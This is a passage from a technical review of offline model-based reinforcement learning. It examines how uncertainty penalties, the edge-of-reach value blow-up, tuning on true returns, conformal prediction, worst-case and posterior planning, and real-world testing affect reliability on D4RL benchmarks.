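The comparison covers only two tasks, both with the HalfCheetah body. On medium-replay, the true-error penalty earned a return 578 higher than MOPO's, about 5 points on the normalized scale, while both heuristic penalties did no better than no penalty. Yu and colleagues treat the true-error version as an upper limit for their approach, yet MOPO beat it on halfcheetah-jump. The true error is a length in state units and MOPO's penalty is a learned standard deviation, so a multiplier λ that suits one may not suit the other. The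 similar scores would show that better error information doesn't help only if each penalty had its own best λ.

MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 over three runs on halfcheetah-jump, almost 4,000 more than the unpenalized version of MOPO. Differences in implementation or chance between runs can therefore change the average nearly as much as the penalty does.

### Settings chosen by the true return

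For most D4RL datasets, Yu and colleagues tried two rollout lengths (1 and 5 steps) with two values of λ (1 and 5) and reported the combination with the best final return in the true simulator. On two datasets they used other values of λ, which worked better.

Reporting only the best of four settings hides failures of the penalty. Suppose that under each setting, the optimizer has a 50% chance of finding a large error that the penalty misses. If the settings fail independently, at least one of them avoids such an error 94% of the time. An offline user has to pick one setting without testing it, and avoids such an error only half the time.

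Lu and colleagues measured how much tuning matters. For each dataset, they used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial based on earlier results, to set the type of penalty, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks. The tuned configurations scored 65.2 on average, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08 across datasets, and the best rollout length from 5 to 47 steps.

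Some of the variation in λ comes from the different penalty formulas, but on the six datasets where the search chose the ensemble standard deviation, λ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. It was 4.46 on Hopper's random data and 37.28 on its medium data, although both use the same body, physics and reward. One explanation is that disagreement understates the error by different factors on different datasets. Another is that the score hardly changes over a wide range of λ, in which case the exact optimum means little.

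The same study has the best evidence that penalties work without such tuning. Lu and colleagues fixed the rollout length at 20 steps, used the ensemble standard deviation everywhere, and let the algorithm adjust λ during training to hold the penalty at a fixed target. This one configuration averaged 49.0, 43% above MOPO. They had developed their analysis on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so Walker2d served as a held-out test.

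The score of 49.0 is probably the closest in that study to what an offline user could expect. Taking the better of two such configurations on each dataset gives 57.8, and full tuning gives 65.2. About a quarter of the tuned score therefore depends on seeing true returns.

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) report the number of trial episodes used to choose a policy. For each method, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from its published ranges. A selection algorithm receives eight of these policies, tries them in the true environment one episode at a time and picks the one that looks best. The nine datasets include a robotic hand, a kitchen and mazes as well as walking bodies.

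On every dataset outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and the related method COMBO ranked sixth or lower among ten algorithms. They never beat plain imitation of the data, however many trial episodes the selection allowed. Jackson and colleagues blame this partly on settings overfitted to the locomotion tasks. The good scores are thus evidence about the tasks researchers used to develop the methods, and poor results elsewhere could have several causes besides a bad penalty. However, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) names inaccurate uncertainty estimates as a frequent cause of poor performance and weak generalization.

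Offline tuning may be possible. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat an ensemble as a set of samples from the possible environments. They tune the dynamics model using an estimate, computed from the dataset, of its expected divergence from the true dynamics, and they tune the planner by its predicted return. They report that this does about as well as a method that tunes with online trials. Their planner's forecast is the median return across the sampled environments, and its average error was less than a quarter of that of an older estimator that needed online tuning.

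If these results hold up more widely, the objection about hidden tuning is much weaker. But the procedure still relies on the ensemble. If every network overrates the leaning gait, the predicted return is too high, and tuning on that return favours settings that let the policy lean.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

On D4RL, MOPO's rollouts start at recorded states and last one or five steps. In Walker2d, five steps are 0.04 seconds of simulated time. A walker that takes half a second to fall can't get far from the data in one rollout, so the optimizer gets little data from the region where the error ratio is likely to be worst.

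For halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, Yu and colleagues used uniformly random actions in the model rollouts instead of the policy's own, because this worked better. This also restricted the search, since the policy learned to prefer the best of the resulting transitions but couldn't steer the rollouts towards states where the model was too optimistic. The ablation that most favours the penalty therefore had a weaker search than a planner that follows its own policy for many steps.

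Earlier model-based methods also get help from the benchmark. Jackson and colleagues point out that these methods, including MOPO, copy the target environment's rule for ending an episode. If an imagined walker tilts past the limit, the rule stops its reward, whatever the learned model would have predicted next. The rule can't help if the model wrongly predicts that the walker stays upright, but it removes one way a fall could earn reward. Jackson and colleagues call access to such a rule unrealistic and keep it only for comparability.

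Long rollouts can also produce good scores. Lu and colleagues used tuned rollouts of 37 steps or more on six of the twelve datasets, and they conclude that longer rollouts with larger penalties usually improve performance. A penalty can therefore support a longer search, at least when the settings are chosen using the true return.

### The edge-of-reach problem

When a rollout stops after five steps, a value network has to estimate all the reward that would follow. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this causes a failure that has nothing to do with errors in the dynamics model. It develops as follows:

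1. Each step of a rollout gives a transition (s, a, r, s′), and training moves the value Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in s′.
2. Some states can occur at the last step of a rollout but, under any policy, at no earlier step. These edge-of-reach states appear in the training data only as s′. Their values serve as targets, but training never corrects them.
3. The network's guesses for these states are too high in some places and too low in others. The policy chooses actions with high estimated value, so it heads for the overestimates.
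4. The inflated targets raise the values of the states before them. The same network covers all of these states, so its guesses at the edge can rise too, and the cycle repeats.

This can happen quickly. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, so the correct value is 100. Suppose also that the network always estimates the edge state to be worth 5% more than the state before it. Each round of training then replaces the earlier state's value Q with 1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q, or about 1 + 1.04Q. Starting from zero, the value passes 10¹⁰ after about 510 rounds. If training also updated the edge state, its own reward and successors would bring the estimate back down.

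To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept the truncated rollouts. The model then has no uncertainty, so every dynamics penalty is zero and all the penalized methods become the same algorithm. The table shows their normalized scores, averaged over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for each body. MOBILE is a leading penalized method, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

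| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With a perfect model, u = 0 is an admissible error estimator, and the theorem of Yu and colleagues guarantees an optimal policy. Scores on Hopper and Walker2d still collapse because the theorem assumes full-length rollouts and an exact maximizer, which the methods lack in practice. So a method can satisfy the assumption about model error and still fail the benchmark. It can also score well because its penalty prevents runaway value estimates, even if the penalty bounds the model's errors poorly.

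Sims and colleagues argue that the second case is common on D4RL. With a learned model and no penalty, value estimates on one Walker2d dataset grew beyond 10¹⁰. Values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the model's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, exactly as in the true environment, so overestimated rewards can't explain the growth. The model could still make rare errors that don't show up in the average, and once the values are stable, such errors could determine which policy performs best.

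The mechanism was tested in a toy world where the state is a point on a plane and each action moves it. The simulator was exact, and rollouts lasted 10 steps of a 30-step task. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, after which the policy began to aim for places it had never tried. From about round 160 it reached edge-of-reach states and ignored the reward. Supplying the correct values at only these states, which made up 0.4% of those seen in training, solved the problem.

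RAVL drops the dynamics penalty and takes the minimum over an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, using EDAC's diversity term to keep them different. In model-free training, this minimum penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones. In RAVL, the policy generates its own training actions, so the minimum mostly lowers the values of states that occur only at the end of a rollout. RAVL needs no estimate of model error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also presents a method without an explicit penalty.

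Dynamics penalties probably help with the edge-of-reach problem by accident, because disagreement tends to be higher further from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's value networks have linear correlations of 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These moderate correlations fit the explanation but don't show how much of a penalized method's score comes from this effect.

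The dynamics penalty can still help. On a benchmark where the policy sees camera images instead of joint angles, Sims and colleagues got better results from RAVL when they kept a disagreement penalty with λ = 10. They think edge-of-reach effects dominate on D4RL because its dynamics models are very accurate, and that elsewhere they may occur together with model error.

A λ that gives good scores on Hopper or Walker2d may be the amount of pessimism that the value network needs, which makes it a poor guide to the size of the model's errors. A better model could also destabilize the value estimates, because less disagreement within the ensemble weakens the penalty that was keeping those estimates stable.

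MOPO's comparison of its heuristic with the true error is less affected. It used HalfCheetah, the body whose score fell least when the true model replaced the learned one, so the near tie is a fairly clean test of how well the heuristic covers model error. But HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the body falls, so one bad prediction reduces total reward less than it would for Hopper or Walker2d, where a fall ends all reward.

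### Rare failures in an average score

Even if a score reflected model error alone, an average over a few training runs would be weak evidence about rare, large failures. At 95% confidence, six runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%.

An average can also hide failures that did occur. Yu and colleagues report 63.3 ± 38.0 for MOPO on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. Four runs scoring 90 and two scoring 10 would give that mean and almost that standard deviation, but so would many less alarming sets of scores. The same paper reports 17.8 ± 19.3 on Walker2d's medium data, but Lu and colleagues got −0.1 ± 0.0 when they ran MOPO with the same settings in their own code. On most other datasets, Lu and colleagues' scores were close to the published ones.

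A single policy's score has the same problem. A Walker2d policy that normally scores 100 but falls immediately in one episode out of 100 loses about 1 point. Chance differences between training runs are often larger than that. With the learned model, MOBILE's standard deviations on the nine datasets in the comparison above were between 0.2 and 2.5 points. The benchmark counts a fall only as lost reward, but a fall may break a real robot.

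Testing a few policies before deployment doesn't solve this if each test is short. Jackson and colleagues trained many Hopper policies with ReBRAC, a model-free method. One group had lower average returns than the consistently good policies but higher returns in its best episodes. When the selection algorithm tried each policy for one episode, it became more likely to prefer one of these worse policies as it tried more policies.

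## Ways to rely less on the tail assumption

An offline learner cannot measure the tail of the error ratio at the points a planner chooses, but it can use a method that depends less on that tail. Each such method needs another assumption, and most still need data that constrain the model at the points the planner chooses.

### Capping the loss outside a trusted region

There is no limit to how badly a penalty can fail where the model is far from its data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a penalty only inside a trusted region and, like MOReL, stops the rollout outside it. The method, MC-ETM, trains an energy function E(s, a, s′) that is low for plausible next states and high for implausible ones. To predict the next state, it starts from a guess and moves in small noisy steps towards lower energy. If the final energy is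 above a threshold, it ends the rollout and counts no reward after that point. Inside the region, the penalty is a multiple of the spread in next-state value across five models.

Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the learned one. The theorem bounds the shortfall by

2β × (expected discounted sum of u over the trusted pairs that π\* visits) + 2R_max/(1 − γ) × P(π\* ever leaves the trusted region)

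This approach assumes that the error is at most βu at every trusted pair, and nothing about errors elsewhere. For R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second factor is 200, so a 1% chance that the best policy leaves the trusted region adds at most 2 to the shortfall.

The bound is only as reliable as the test that decides which state-action pairs to trust. The training loss compares the energy of a recorded next state with the energies of 20 alternatives for the same state and action. Adding any function g(s, a) to the energy leaves these comparisons unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine how the lowest energy at one pair compares with the lowest energy at another, yet the test applies one threshold to all pairs.

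The evidence that the test still works is a linear correlation of 0.79 between energy and prediction error on HalfCheetah's medium data. That experiment created unfamiliar samples by adding random noise, which rarely produces the pairs an optimizer moves towards, where the model is too optimistic and the energy is still low. The paper recommends setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the energies in the training data, but its reported scores use thresholds tuned separately for each dataset, ranging from −10 to 5.

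MC-ETM averages 80.8 on twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. The next table shows the scores on the medium datasets after removing one part of the method.

| Body | Full method | No region test | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the penalty lowers the score by 22 to 38 points, while removing the region test lowers it by only 3 to 14. Most of the gain therefore still comes from the penalty, which relies on the error ratio staying below a fixed multiplier, although the penalty may also help by stabilizing the value estimates. The numbers are provisional, since the preprint's conclusion has a blank where the size of its improvement should be.

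### Certificates for errors with a known range

Rewards and scores often have known limits, and a known range can replace an assumption about the tail. Suppose each candidate's error averages zero, has variance v and is never larger than c in size. By Bernstein's inequality, the errors of all K candidates are, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(2v log(K/δ)) + (c/3) log(K/δ)

The first term is the bound for sub-Gaussian errors, and the second is the price of not knowing the shape of the tail.

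Using this requires an estimate of v. Afrin and Shihab draw two answers to the same prompt and take the difference between the errors on them, which removes any error shared by all answers to that prompt. They measure this difference against two references with independent noise, as in their remedy for noisy references, and multiply the two results, which gives 2v on average. The certificate then adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of pairs.

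On the school mathematics problems, the allowance from 80 pairs was much larger than the estimated variance of about 0.017. The certificate was valid in all 855 settings, but only because it had reached the largest value the range allows.

Even the roughly 100,000 pairs that a useful allowance requires would not make the certificate informative. At 95% confidence with only two candidates, the second term of the formula is 1.23c, which is more than the largest possible error. Afrin and Shihab also give a sharper version of the inequality, but with 32 candidates its bound drops below c only if the variance is under about 0.0006c².

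Limits on the range and variance of the error do not rule out the rare large errors that an optimizer tends to select. With c = 1, a variance of 0.017 is compatible with an error of 1 in about 1.7% of answers and tiny errors in the rest. A search over 32 independent answers would then meet at least one of these large errors 42% of the time.

A planner also needs calibration pairs drawn from the same distribution of plans that its search samples from, but an offline learner doesn't have the true outcomes of those plans.

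### Conformal prediction for chosen points

Recalibration sets the multiplier λ from measured errors instead of an assumed distribution. Let R₁, …, R_n be the next-state error ratios on n held-out transitions. To keep the probability that a new ratio exceeds λ to at most α, conformal prediction sets λ to the k-th smallest held-out ratio, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. This works if the new ratio is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 ratios is equally likely, because the new ratio is then equally likely to have any rank.

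The largest of 999 held-out ratios is a valid λ for a miss rate of one in 1,000, even if the ratios follow a power law. Singh's multipliers often failed on another model because the new model's ratios were not exchangeable with the old ones. Transitions from the same trajectory also resemble each other, so the exchangeable unit should usually be a whole trajectory.

An optimizer breaks exchangeability by choosing unusual points. If the new points come from a known distribution q and the held-out points from a known distribution p, the method can correct for this by weighting each point by q(x)/p(x). It then takes a weighted quantile of the ratios, including the new point with its ratio set to infinity.

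Suppose a policy leans at every step, but only one recorded transition in 10,000 is a lean. Leaning transitions then get a weight of 10,000 and all others get zero. Among 100,000 held-out transitions, about ten lean, and the largest of their ratios is a valid λ with 10/11, or 91%, coverage. Reaching 95% takes 19 leaning transitions, and so about 190,000 held-out ones. With 1,000 held-out transitions, probably none lean, and λ is infinite. An infinite λ correctly reflects the lack of data on leaning, whereas five networks can agree, and so have a small standard deviation, without any such data.

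These weights also treat q as fixed in advance, whereas a trained policy depends on the data and on the model's errors. In 2022, Clara Fannjiang and colleagues extended conformal prediction to this situation for the design of proteins and called it feedback covariate shift. Let q_D(x) be the probability that a design algorithm proposes x after training on the dataset D. To test a hypothetical outcome y for the proposed x, the method adds (x, y) to the data. It then weights each of the n + 1 points by

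q_D′(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)

where D′ contains all the points except the i-th. In other words, each point counts according to how likely the algorithm would have been to propose it after learning from the others. The prediction set contains every outcome y that is not too extreme under these weights, and it covers the truth at the stated rate for any error distribution.

The method needs exact knowledge of p and of q_D for every dataset D. The rule that turns inputs into outcomes must also stay the same, and anything the algorithm proposes must have had some chance of appearing in the original data. A protein designer who chose the initial sequences at random and fits a simple regression can meet these conditions. An offline learner usually doesn't know p, and with a dataset of a million transitions, the method as stated would need a million training runs for each hypothetical outcome.

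A planner that always carries out the highest-scoring plan puts all of q on one point, so the recorded points normally get zero weight and the interval is infinite. A planner that samples plans at random, favouring those with high predicted returns, gives a finite interval more often, but the interval tends to widen as the sampling becomes greedier.

### Planning against the worst model in a set

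Robust planning drops the error distribution altogether. It takes a set M of models that fit the data and looks for

max over π of (min over m in M of the return of π in model m)

If the set of models M contains the true dynamics, the worst return in M is never above the true return. This holds for every policy at once, including the one the optimizer picks. RAMBO, which Marc Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2022, approximates this worst case by training a policy and a model against each other. The model is trained to lower the policy's value while still fitting the recorded transitions.

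The guarantee no longer holds if the truth lies outside M. If M consists of the five networks in the walking example, their lowest prediction for the leaning gait is still 2.9 metres per second, so that gait still scores highest. RAMBO is less restricted because its model can move away from its starting point. It might reach a model in which the lean ends in a fall, but nothing in the recordings pushes it towards that one.

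RAMBO's scores are unimpressive. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists an average of 68.9 on the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 70.3 for MOPO. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* lists a RAMBO score of 1.6 on Walker2d's expert data, where most of the methods it lists exceed 100. It attributes this to excessive pessimism, since a worst-case planner assigns all its belief to the most adverse model.

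The paper's own method, PhyB, is a softer version of worst-case planning. It draws ten models from a larger pool. For each state and action, it keeps the five that predict the lowest next-state value and averages them, giving lower predictions more weight. If it kept only one model, it would be ordinary worst-case planning.

Its theorem shows how much depends on having the truth in the set. Let k be the number of models kept, δ the probability that the true model is missing from the ten, and d the largest total-variation distance between the truth and the kept models in that case. On average, the planner's estimate exceeds the true return by at most

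2δγ²R_max d/(1 − γ)³ + λγ (log k)/(1 − γ)

Here λ controls how evenly PhyB spreads the weights, and is not a penalty multiplier. For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the first term is about two million times δd. Returns range from −100 to 100, so δd has to be below about 0.0001 for the bound to rule out any possible return. Even if the true model is always in the set, the second term is about 53 at the paper's settings of k = 5 and λ = 0.33. The paper calls its estimate a strict lower bound in that case, but the formula supports this only for k = 1.

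The paper describes the condition as easy to meet with good data coverage and a large pool of models. This is doubtful for neural networks trained on one dataset, because enlarging the pool adds models with the same gaps.

PhyB does well in practice, averaging 91.0 on 18 D4RL datasets with the same settings for all of them. Its estimated return stayed below the true return throughout training on HalfCheetah. Planning against a single model from the pessimistic subset lowered the average on the three medium datasets from 93.1 to 82.4.

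More pessimism did not help on the three medium-expert datasets either. PhyB's average score was 117.3 when it drew five models and kept them all, and 109.1 when it drew twelve and kept the worst five. Excess caution lowers scores on these tasks more than trusting the model does, so they are a weak test of a method designed to limit disasters.

### Planning over a posterior

Bayesian planning maximizes the average return over a posterior distribution of models instead of the worst return. The Bayesian reply to the optimizer's curse shows that a correct posterior would make the penalty unnecessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* introduces NEUBAY, which approximates the posterior with 100 networks. It draws one network for each rollout and uses it throughout. The policy has memory, so it can infer from early transitions which kind of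 world it is in and adapt.

The paper illustrates the benefit with a two-armed slot machine. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the data contain no pulls of arm 1. Ensemble disagreement is about ten times larger for arm 1, so a planner with a large enough penalty always chooses arm 0. The Bayesian planner tries arm 1 briefly and stays with whichever arm pays better, so it loses a little if arm 1 is worse and gains a lot if it is better. This benefit depends on mistakes doing little harm. A walking robot that tries the steep lean to learn about it may not be able to try again.

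NEUBAY subtracts no penalty, but it ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds its largest value on the dataset. The table shows NEUBAY's average score on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets under different settings. Here λ multiplies the disagreement after it is divided by its average on the data.

| Change from the default | Average score |
|---|---|
| None: 100 networks, no penalty, cut at the largest disagreement in the data | 80.1 |
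| 20 networks | 71.6 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 73.1 |
| Penalty with λ = 5 | 57.4 |
| Cut at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 |
| Cut at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |

Cutting rollouts more strictly should reduce model error, but it ruins performance because short rollouts bring back the runaway value estimates of the edge-of-reach problem. The value network's estimate at the cut has a weight of 0.99⁵ = 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY's rollouts often last hundreds of steps, so they depend much less on that estimate.

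Such long rollouts need a model whose errors don't explode. NEUBAY applies layer normalization, which rescales a network's hidden features to a fixed length. This limits the predicted change in state per step to at most √k‖W‖, where k is the number of hidden features and ‖W‖ is the size of the output weights, so the predicted state can drift at most linearly with the number of steps. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, predictions without layer normalization diverged after about ten steps. The bound puts a hard limit on part of the tail, but a model can be disastrously wrong well within it, for example by predicting that a leaning walker stays up, which takes only small changes at each step.

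The averages hide cases in which a penalty was clearly needed. Adding one raised NEUBAY's score on Hopper from 54.2 to 105.8 with the medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 with the random data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, compared with 5 of 7 with moderate coverage. One would expect the networks to share the most error on narrow data, though the paper doesn't measure this. The reported scores also come from tuning two settings per dataset on the true return, so an offline user should expect lower scores.

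*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PSPO, a method that reweights ten networks during training. Each network's weight is proportional to exp(−βF), where F is the average squared difference between the current value estimate and the target that the network implies. PSPO adds no uncertainty penalty but limits the policy's divergence from the behaviour data.

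The term "posterior" is used loosely here, because F measures how well a network's predictions match the current value estimates, not how well they match recorded transitions. If the value estimates for the lean are too high, a network that predicts a successful lean will match them and gain weight.

The weights also often concentrate on very few networks. Lin and colleagues convert them into an effective number of models, which would be ten if all the weights were equal. With their default β = 1, this number was between 1.3 and 2.0 on the HalfCheetah datasets they examined and between 3.3 and 7.5 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the method is therefore close to planning in one learned model.

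PSPO averages 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest baseline. Lin and colleagues report p ≈ 0.029 for this difference, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Removing the limit on divergence lowered the score by 79% on Walker2d's expert data and by 13% on Hopper's medium data.

The model consistently predicted higher returns than PSPO achieved. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that the method avoids excessive pessimism, but it also means that the predicted return is not a safe estimate of performance for someone without a simulator. Their convergence theorem shows that the weights, values and policy converge, but not that the resulting policy performs well in the true environment.

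### Testing the chosen plan

Without information from outside the ensemble, none of these methods can detect an error that every model shares. The most direct way to get that information is to run the plan on the real system. If these test episodes play no part in choosing the plan, their average return is an unbiased estimate of the plan's expected return, however hard the optimizer searched and however the model's errors are distributed.

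The precision of the estimated mean return depends on the range of returns and the number of test episodes. For returns between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 20 independent episodes within about 30 points of the true mean with 95% confidence, and the average of 1,000 episodes within about 4. Rare failures take more tests, since it takes about 3,000 episodes without a fall to show, with 95% confidence, that the policy falls less than once in 1,000 episodes.

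Using the tests to choose among several finalists brings back the optimizer's curse in a much weaker form. With ten equally good finalists and normal errors, the winner's test average is too high by about 1.5 standard errors, or only 0.15 standard deviations of a single episode's return if each finalist runs for 100 episodes. Searching a million plans in the model would overstate the winner's return by 4.9 standard deviations of the model's error, and more tests inside the model would not reduce this.

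Where real trials are too dangerous, testing policies in an independent model can partly replace them. That model needs information from outside the recordings, because another network trained on them, or on a held-back half of them, would have the same gaps. A physics engine qualifies because it contains equations for gravity and contact. These allowed Singh's test to reveal failures in policies that almost never fell in the learned simulators. But a physics engine has its own errors, such as wrong friction, and a policy could pass by relying on an error that the learned model shares.

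A check can also fail to distinguish between candidates. Afrin and Shihab tried to use programming tasks with automatic tests as a reference, but the language model that wrote the answers passed none of them. Similarly, if the real robot falls with every finalist gait, the tests don't show which gait is closest to working. The recorded falls are still useful for retraining, but the learner is then no longer strictly offline.

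| Approach | What it assumes instead of a light tail | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Capped loss outside a trusted region | The penalty covers the error at every trusted pair | The optimizer finds a pair that passes the region test despite a large error |
| Bernstein certificate | Errors have a known range, and calibration points come from the search distribution | Rare errors near the limit of the range, or a search that leaves the calibration distribution |
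| Conformal prediction | New points are exchangeable with held-out ones, or the shift between them is known exactly | The optimizer picks points with no counterpart in the data, or the shift is unknown |
| Worst-case planning | The set of models contains the true dynamics | All the models in the set share an error |
| Planning over a posterior | The truth is like a draw from the posterior | The networks share an error, or the policy cannot recover from an exploratory mistake |
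| Testing the chosen plan | Test conditions match those of use, and any independent model has different errors | Failures too rare for the number of tests, or a reference with the same error as the model |
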